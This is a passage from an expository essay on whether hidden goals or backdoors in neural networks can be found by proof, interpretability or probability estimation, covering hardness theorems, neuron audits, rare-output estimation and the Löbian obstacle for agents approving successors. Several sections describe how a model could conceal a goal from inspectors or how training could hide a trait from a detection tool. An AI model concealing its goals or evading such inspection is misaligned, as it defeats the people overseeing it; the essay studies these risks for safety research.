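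If training can't learn a large parity, it seems unlikely to learn a digital signature check without help. It seems even less likely to learn one as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, because inputs that never occur in training have no effect on the average error.

However, gradient descent can learn the parity of a few bits, because there are relatively few possible sets of them (about 166 million for three bits out of 1,000). The theorem also assumes that the learner sees only final answers. If each example also included the running parity, every step would depend on at most two bits. People often show their working when they write, so a language model trained on their text may learn computations that it could not learn from final answers alone.

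### A network that can learn anything

But Abbe and Sandon also proved that a specially built network, trained on one example at a time, can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including large parities. The same starting network works for every secret set.

Abbe and Sandon's construction turns the network into a computer. Some parts carry out calculations, and others ensure that each training update changes particular weights by a controlled amount, so that those weights can serve as memory. Training then runs whatever learning program the designer has built in, such as a solver for linear equations. A correct prediction produces no update, so the network would learn only from its mistakes. To stop this from distorting the results, they add random bits to the examples.

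This is a very unnatural way to train a network. The designer supplies the algorithm that solves the problem before training begins, and the training examples only provide its data. Developers normally start from random weights, which contain no such algorithm. They also average each update over a batch of examples, and the construction fails when the batches are large enough.

The result still rules out any theorem that gradient descent can never learn such functions. The negative theorem assumes that training averages over all possible inputs. Its extension to finite batches requires batches that are very large compared with the network's size and the number of steps, so it may not cover a real training run. The case against accidental cryptography therefore depends partly on how developers train networks.

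### Hard problems without an attacker

Other theorems suggest that hard cases are common. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, asked whether a little randomness would remove them. An adversary chooses the weights of a ReLU network, then random noise slightly changes every weight and bias. A learner sees random inputs with the noisy network's outputs and has to predict its outputs on new inputs. If learning were hard only for finely tuned weights, the noise should make it easy.

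It does for networks with one hidden layer, but Daniely and colleagues proved that no efficient learner can succeed on every three-layer ReLU network the adversary might choose. They assume, much as Jain and colleagues do for their obfuscator, that simple generators can stretch a short secret string into a longer one that looks random.

In the proof, the adversary builds the secret string into the network. An input specifies which few secret bits to combine, and the output is the resulting bit of the longer string. A learner who could predict new outputs could also predict new bits of the longer string, which would then no longer look random. The noise does not help the learner because the sums that matter are either at most −1 or at least 2, and the noise changes them by at most ½.

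Daniely and Vardi showed earlier that even networks with random weights and one hidden layer can be infeasible to learn if the inputs can follow any distribution. Their result assumes that it is hard to prove that random logical formulas have no solution.

These theorems show that hard networks are not isolated cases, but they don't show that training produces them. In the proof with noise, an adversary still designs the network, and the noise only perturbs it. A network with random weights has not been trained yet. A more basic objection is that training is itself an efficient learning method, so if no efficient method can learn a function from examples, ordinary training on such examples can't produce a network that computes it.

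The theorems also limit people who test a network's behavior more than people who inspect its weights. In the proof, only one layer's weights depend on the secret string, and an inspector who knew the design could probably read the string from those weights.

Inspection also fails on the random, shrinking first layer that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, even when the trainer is honest. This layer is a standard component of machine learning, and by chance it gives almost identical outputs for some pairs of different pictures. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can find a pair whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those of the closest pairs, even with access to all the weights.

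### Would this kind of hardness hide a goal?

A pair of colliding pictures is a poor model of a hidden goal. A system that pursues a goal has to recognise opportunities to do so, and those opportunities have to arise in the world. A colliding pair is a coincidence in the network's arithmetic, and the network has no mechanism that searches for it. If no efficient process can find such a pair, one is also very unlikely to turn up in normal use.

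A hidden goal may go undetected even when no hard mathematical problem protects it. For example, a model might change its behavior only after a certain date. Testers would miss this if they never tried the right inputs, and inspectors would miss it if they couldn't identify the part of the network that registers the date. This concealment is much weaker than the kind the theorems describe, and better tools might defeat it.

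Similarly, ARC thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit in ARC's impossibility proof. It thinks a trained network could much more plausibly be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, behaving well except in rare situations, for reasons that nobody can read from its weights. Because people still can't understand most of what happens inside trained networks, ARC concludes that obfuscation may be a problem in practice. Even CSER, which rejected the argument from undecidability, accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

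This argument is based on what researchers can't currently read in networks, so its strength depends on whether networks are inherently hard to read or researchers have been using the wrong tools.

### When something rewards concealment

The claim that nobody is hiding anything could also become false without a dishonest developer.

Suppose a capable model has a goal that its developers would remove if they found it. The model would then have a reason to conceal the goal, since doing so would help achieve it. This would make inspection much harder only if the model also understood its situation, knew roughly how developers inspect it, and could influence what they find. Concealment would also have to leave performance high enough that training didn't remove it.

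The ability to influence the findings is the most doubtful of these premises. A network can affect its own weights only indirectly, through the outputs that training rewards or penalises. The premise becomes more plausible if AI systems design or train their successors. Such a system would be a trainer, so the theorems about planted backdoors would apply to it as they do to the company that builds the bank's loan network.

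A second argument is that training can hide a trait from a detection tool even if the model doesn't understand anything. Suppose developers penalise a network during training whenever a tool detects an unwanted trait in its internal values. Training can reduce the penalty equally by removing the trait or by changing it into a form that the tool doesn't detect. If the trait improves performance and gradient descent can reach an undetected form of it, training may favour that form. The undetected form need not be cryptographically secure, because it has to evade only the tool used in training, and a different tool might still find it.

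Attempts to make models forget dangerous information provide some evidence that training can conceal things by accident. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some appeared to work through mechanisms resembling backdoors. The developers wanted the knowledge gone, but a model that stops using it can score as well as one that has lost it. Shone and Dunlap found signs of the concealment partly by examining individual neurons, so it did not defeat inspection.

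### How readable are real neurons?

For years, many researchers thought individual neurons could not be interpreted. In this literature, a neuron is a hidden unit in one of a transformer's MLP layers. The best-known example of the difficulty was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that when a network has too few neurons to give each concept its own, it represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

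In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view, which he had helped to create, was largely a mistake. For example, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the same image model. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer.

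The estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because the two can have different roles. About 90% had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable.

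Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise. It depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what counts as one job. For instance, the auditing tool classified a neuron for the *Titanic* as having unrelated jobs, because it looked only at earlier words and didn't account for the neuron often predicting the word "boat". A neuron's history also explains many apparent mixtures. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

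Other studies support parts of this view with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, 2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B added the name "John" both in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospel of John. Judged only by what activated it, the neuron seemed to respond to unrelated topics.

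The most detailed tests come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), whose *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* is a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. But they also found that some neurons have unrelated roles.

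The main counter-evidence is that larger models tend to need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by a group called inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the three other families of standard models tested, though by as little as 1.4 times in one of them. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied needs 12% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that is always on. These results don't measure how readable each neuron is. The group plans a separate test of the 90% estimate.

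*Media Monitor* also reports stronger scepticism from Chris Potts of Stanford, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may both be reasonable, because a researcher can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

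Together, the neuron studies are good evidence that ordinary training does not scramble networks the way an obfuscator would, because an obfuscated circuit would not have many parts with short, accurate descriptions.

### Why readable neurons don't make a readable goal

A network can be hard to verify even when each of its parts is easy to understand. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, each ReLU unit only detects whether one particular clause is false, so an auditor could describe every unit perfectly. Deciding whether any input satisfies every clause at once is still NP-hard, because the difficulty comes from how the units combine.

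A small unexplained fraction of a large model can also contain many neurons. The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, so if 3% of them were unreadable, that would be about 8,600 neurons. A goal that affects behaviour only occasionally might depend on far fewer.

The audits are least informative about rare behaviour. Removing the mechanism for something that happens on one prompt in a billion would barely change the average loss, so a test based on loss would count that mechanism as unimportant. A description based on ordinary text can miss it too. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and a neuron might have a more worrying second role that never appears in the sample. In a reply to the Goodfire studies, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of prompts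 matters because interpretability research originally aimed to anticipate problems in new situations. However, the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, and a similar search might reveal some hidden triggers.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Sen Sharma and colleagues transferred a stated goal from one program to another by copying the outputs of attention heads. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that superposition is unlikely in neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that carries information between layers. If that is right, the information passing between neurons could be unreadable even if the neurons themselves are readable.

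Finally, a list of what neurons detect does not show what the system is trying to achieve. The mouse that wants cheese and the mouse that wants to avoid it but always chooses badly could both have a neuron that detects cheese. An inspector would need to know how the network uses that information to choose actions, and whether it would do so the same way in a new situation.

### Evidence that would favour each side

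If inspectors found no hidden goals in ordinary networks, there might be none, or the inspectors might be unable to find them, so the result would not settle the dispute. A better test would use networks whose misbehaviour is already known. One team could train networks by ordinary methods and identify some that misbehave only in rare circumstances. A second team would then try to predict the misbehaviour from the weights, without seeing any examples of it.

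Shone and Dunlap have done something similar with networks that researchers fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, including backdoors. Examining neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours. But the auditor could compare each network with its version from before fine-tuning, and no such version exists for a goal that develops gradually over a whole training run.

If inspectors succeeded without that comparison, and kept succeeding as models grew, that would be strong evidence that the worst-case theorems have little to do with ordinary training. A proof that the conjectured easy problem is easy for a realistic training method would also be strong evidence of this. If well-equipped inspectors repeatedly failed on networks that nobody had tried to disguise, that would suggest the theorems do apply. The most direct evidence that they apply would be a network trained from random weights on ordinary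 data that developed a behaviour whose trigger was as hard to find as a one-way function is to invert.

Researchers could study training that penalises readable internals by using one tool to apply the penalty and several unrelated tools to check the result. If the other tools still found the trait, the concealment would be superficial. If they all failed to detect it while the behaviour remained, ordinary gradient descent would have produced a form of obfuscation that nobody designed.

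## Can explanations short of proof do the work?

A researcher who knows how a network computes its answers may not need to check every input, as with the 40-bit network. Some researchers use explanations of how trained networks work to shorten proofs about them. Others give up on proof and use the explanations to estimate how often a network fails.

### Proofs shortened by understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

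The weights show how the models do this. The head's attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one, so a 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as a 40. The model copies the number that gets the most.

This explanation shortens the proof. Because the head averages over the numbers it reads, a model that handles each of the smaller numbers separately also handles a mixture of them. For example, checking inputs such as 30, 30, 50, 20 and 10, 10, 50, 20 is enough to cover the input 30, 10, 50, 20. The proof therefore only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers.

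Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on the explanation to different degrees. The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

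The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For lists of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second strategy takes under two minutes to guarantee an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

However, high accuracy is a much weaker property than never failing. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows failures on about 790,000 of 16.8 million inputs, and a single planted failure could easily be among them.

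Later work has extended the method, but not very far. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects. Its proofs ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful guarantee. Proofs can therefore help researchers choose between explanations that both seem to fit.

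Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle with a crosscoder, a second network that describes many layers of the original network using one shared set of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Any explanation leaves out some details of the weights, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these details. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 small effects, each equal to +1 or −1. If they are unrelated, their sum is typically about 100 in magnitude, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case assumptions could make a bound useless even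 when the actual error was small. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments that fall short of proof. The basic rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

Suppose two circuit outputs, A and B, each equal 1 on half of all random inputs. With no other information, the estimated chance that both are 1 is ½ × ½, or 25%. Someone then reads the circuits and finds that A is the majority vote of three bits, x, f and g, while B is the majority vote of x, h and k. The outputs share x, so they are connected. If x is 1, each output has a ¾ chance of being 1, and if x is 0, each has a ¼ chance. The estimate becomes

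½ × (¾ × ¾) + ½ × (¼ × ¼) = 5/16, or about 31%.

Someone else notices that h is always the opposite of f. If x is 0, A needs f to be 1 and B needs h to be 1, so A and B can't both be 1. If x is 1, A and B are both 1 half the time. The estimate goes back to 25%. If there are no more connections to find, the first observation was correct but made the estimate worse. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect that correct observations will sometimes make even the best method's estimates worse.

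If circuits A and B each output 1 half the time, a proof from that fact alone can show only that the chance of both outputting 1 is between 0 and 50%. Running the circuits on 1,000 random inputs and counting typically gives an answer within about 1.4 percentage points, but sampling relies on the untested inputs resembling the tested ones. A heuristic argument derives the number from how the circuits work, although a new argument can always overturn it.

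The number doesn't include the risk that everyone has missed a connection. For example, treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent suggests that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, which mathematicians believe is true. The same reasoning suggests that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, which is false because one of the two numbers is always even.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program that could take any set of heuristic arguments about a quantity and return a sensible estimate. They listed six properties it should have but knew of no program with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint of whatever bounds anyone has proved. If nobody has proved anything about two bits, this program gives each of their four combinations a 50% chance, so the chances add up to 200% instead of 100%.

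### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic arguments can replace proofs only if surprising behaviour always has a reason that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that this is true of mathematics in general. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there would be an explanation.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

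- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Property P is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,000 such cases. The chance that there are none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, or e^(−2ⁿ) in general. A circuit with the property therefore probably has structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice could include this fact.

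Less extreme coincidences may need no explanation. Hilton notes that ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck.

The advice doesn't have to amount to a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It then has about a 37% chance of having property P. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, even though there may be no further explanation for why the circuit has it. V will therefore probably also accept many similar circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject every random circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to the unlikely claim that NP = coNP.

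There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman, who works at ARC, reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments, but larger circuits may be different. ARC dropped an earlier version, which was about circuits that always output 1, partly because V could pass by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC thinks the current version might also be true for an uninteresting reason.

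The conjecture is also about circuits rather than neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version for very wide neural networks but are agnostic about whether it is true. They recommend networks whose units have outputs that average zero when the inputs are normally distributed, which excludes ordinary ReLU units.

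Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees less than a verifier needs. It implies that good advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could be the original code and the obfuscator's random numbers, which an inspector wouldn't have. The conjecture also limits V's mistakes only on random circuits, so V could accept a circuit that flips every bit except on a couple of inputs chosen to make the property fail. V might therefore miss the kind of rare exception that matters most for safety.

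### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers can estimate how likely a random input is to be bad, instead of asking whether a bad input exists. This can be easy even when finding a bad input is infeasible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a 256-bit hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a random input produces it.

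They tested this idea on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens of various kinds, such as Python code or Spanish words. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs and picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so random testing would almost never have produced these tokens.

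The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having favoured them. Suppose only one word triggers the output, and that word normally appears in one in a million inputs. A tester could put the word in half the inputs and count each occurrence of the output as two millionths of an occurrence. The average would then be one in a million, which is the output's true probability.

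Another method, based on the presumption of independence, split the model's final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing 65,536 examples of each part gave 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random testing. It also has an advantage against hidden behaviour, because it doesn't have to find an input that triggers it.

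Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens. The independence method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton had also used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice.

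Parulekar and Liu instead divide a rare event into stages. For example, if each of nine stages has a one in ten chance of leading to the next, the whole event has a one in a billion chance. Their method did better than the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. But the independence method can still be the better choice if underestimating a risk is considered much worse than overestimating it.

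### Beating random tests on random networks

ARC has since turned to simpler networks, where it can estimate an average output without running the network. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks with random weights. The method tracks, layer by layer, the average and spread of each unit's values, how the values of different units vary together, and how far the values depart from a bell curve.

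The 40-bit network shows why these departures matter for rare events. On random inputs, the sum inside its unit averages −19, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the sum followed a bell curve with this average and spread, it would exceed zero on about one input in a billion, which is roughly 1,000 times too often. The correct rate is 1 in 2⁴⁰, because all 40 bits have to match and they are independent.

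In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. When it had eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network. It remained better than the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

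Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that a method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given information about how training produced the weights. This bold claim would mean, for example, that someone could accurately estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

### The distance to a large model

These results don't carry over to trained networks. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method assumes that values inside the network stay close to bell curves, and training can create specific departures from that shape that the method doesn't track. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models, and Kimi K2 has more than two billion times as many parameters.

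ARC hopes to close this gap by recording structure as training adds it to the weights, which might also get around obfuscation. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

The problem is also harder to state for a large model. The tests on language models used random tokens as input and counted a single output token as the rare event. A harmful action by an AI agent might take thousands of tokens and occur in response to realistic prompts.

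Wu and Hilton suggest looking for deceptive alignment by choosing an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every situation the model might meet after training. But if a model misbehaved on just one ten-token prompt, the chance of a random ten-token prompt triggering the misbehavior would be about 10⁻⁴⁷. Overlooking one connection inside the network could make an estimate of that probability completely wrong, and even a correct estimate would not protect against an attacker who knew the prompt.

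A less ambitious version would still be useful. A model that answers a billion prompts a day would take a one-in-a-billion action about once a day, and developers would want to know this before releasing it. Wu and Hilton's study covered probabilities this small, but only for single tokens in models with at most four layers.

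## Can an agent trust the goals of one smarter than itself?

A developer can estimate how often a model will act harmfully only if they can recognise a harmful action. This is hard when the model is better than the developer at the task, because its actions may be good or bad for reasons the developer can't follow. To trust such a system, people would need to be confident about its goals without judging its actions one by one.

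### Knowing who will win but not how

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced a version of this problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the attempt and told him that nobody could write that story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which quotes Vinge's account, applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers played much worse than that, so they could not have predicted all of its moves.

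The programmers could still find out any particular move by running the program, just as a developer can see a network's output by running the network. But the machine computes the move, and seeing it may not help the programmers judge whether it is good.

People who cannot predict a chess player's moves can still be confident about who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player asked to predict either man's next move can only guess the move that looks best to them, so they make the same prediction for both men. Their belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only their prediction that he will win.

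Arbital describes an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities an amateur assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The amateur's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move the amateur thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, Deep Blue has probably found something the amateur missed.

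This confidence depends on knowing that Deep Blue is playing to win. Its programmers knew this because they wrote the procedure that searches through possible moves and the rule that scores the resulting positions. A program with the same search and the opposite goal would lose just as reliably. A system's goal matters more for predicting the outcome as the system becomes more capable.

Some forecasts require less knowledge of the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. But knowing only that a system will gather energy efficiently does little to help an overseer decide whether to allow it.

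An observer can also infer a goal from results, for example when a player's strange moves keep leading to victory. The CoinRun agents show how this can fail, since they reliably reached the coin while it was at the end of the level. A surprising action may be a good idea that people missed or, if the system has the wrong goal, an effective step towards something they would have prevented. Someone who can't evaluate the action can't tell which it is without already knowing the goal.

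### Approving a design in the abstract

The same problem arises when one AI system builds or becomes a more capable one. In a 2015 report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called reliable reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection". MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the first system has to reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart.

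Standard decision theory doesn't describe how an agent could reason about a successor smarter than itself. Backward induction, for instance, works from the last decision in a plan back to the first, so an agent using it must already know what its successor would do in every situation. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that existing methods might prove that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that an AI general running a whole war would be harder to verify because it would have far more freedom to invent strategies that nobody had listed.

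An abstract approval instead takes the form "whatever action the successor takes, that action will be safe", without specifying the action. The simplest way to justify such an approval is to build a successor that acts only after proving that its action is safe. MIRI didn't expect real agents to rely entirely on formal proofs, but considered them the best available model of abstract reasoning. Engineers also use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

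### Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons by proof uses some formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Someone who trusts T would like to say, for any statement P, "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, severely restricts when T itself can prove this:

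*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Make a new theory U by adding "P is false" to T's axioms. U can now prove that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. U can follow this argument, so U proves that U is consistent.
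4. By Gödel's theorem, U must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

T can therefore vouch for its own proofs of P only when it can already prove P.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying agents in a 2013 paper, *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an agent controls a chemical plant and acts only when T proves that its action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Before it does so, it must prove in T that every action the successor takes will be safe:

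1. The agent knows from the successor's design that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe.
2. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
3. The agent can't predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs this statement for every possible b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement for a given b only if T also proves that b is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove every action safe in advance, including the action of flooding the plant.

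The agent might try to rule out flooding separately, by showing that the successor will never find a proof that flooding is safe. But if T proves that flooding is unsafe, showing this amounts to showing that T is consistent, which the agent cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The agent could simulate the successor's whole search and check the result, but then it would have to do all the successor's thinking itself.

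The agent can't prove that its successor is safe, even though the successor may be. It has the same difficulty with its own future decisions, since tomorrow's version of itself is also a successor that uses T. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop on open problems, describes one result, the "AI suicide problem", in which an agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will remain safe.

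A stronger theory lets an agent approve one more generation. Let T₁ be T plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T proves P, then P". An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. Adding the same kind of axioms for T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the successor uses T and can't approve anyone. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, T₁ can prove that T is consistent, which T itself can't prove.

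Combining the axioms of all these theories doesn't help for long. An agent with the combined theory could approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀ or any other numbered theory, but the first successor would have to use one of them, and each later successor would need a lower-numbered theory than the one before.

### Trust without a countdown

Herreshoff showed how to build an endless descending sequence of theories, so that an agent using any of them can approve a successor using the next. This "waterfall" allows unlimited generations but creates the opposite problem, in which agents trust their successors too much. Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a button eventually. It reasons that tomorrow's successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it today. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers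 call this the procrastination paradox.

A comment in *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox* suggests that an agent would probably avoid the paradox if its goal became less valuable the longer it was delayed. A modified waterfall also avoids it, but according to *Vingean Reflection*, waterfall agents must still modify themselves at every step for their earlier versions to keep trusting them.

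Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets the agent and its successor use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified number k, and its extra axioms guarantee that anything the theory proves about k also holds for k − 1. For example, suppose the goal is to avoid accidents for k steps. The successor acts on a proof that there will be no accidents in the k steps after it takes over. From this, the agent can conclude that there will be none in the first k − 1 of those steps. If the agent's own first step is also safe, that makes k safe steps, which is all it needed to prove. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the agent's conclusion is always slightly weaker than the statement the successor proved.

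The drawback is that the agent can trust others only about the future. Suppose it faces a hard decision and sees that an exact copy of itself has already worked out the same decision. The copy's proof covers k steps, but the agent may rely on only k − 1 of them, which is one too few, so it has to redo the work. One commenter on *Vingean Reflection* regards this as an advantage, because some version of the agent should actually have checked each decision.

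Agents built on most of these designs can't trust their own notes either. If such an agent proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later, it can conclude that T proves the theorem but not that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that an agent that believes "T proves P", or "T proves that T proves P", could act as if P were true without adding P to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem but doesn't remove the original obstacle.

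### Trust in probabilities

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent that assigns probabilities might escape it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced Paul Christiano's approach, in which an agent knows its own probabilities almost exactly. Whenever its probability for a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does.

The word "almost" prevents paradoxes. Take the statement "my probability for this statement is below 50%". If the agent's probability were below 50%, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain that the statement was true and its probability would be 100%. If the agent's probability were above 50%, it would be certain that the statement was false and its probability would be 0%. The only consistent probability is exactly 50%. The agent can be certain that its probability is between 49.9% and 50.1%, but it can't tell on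 which side of 50% it falls.

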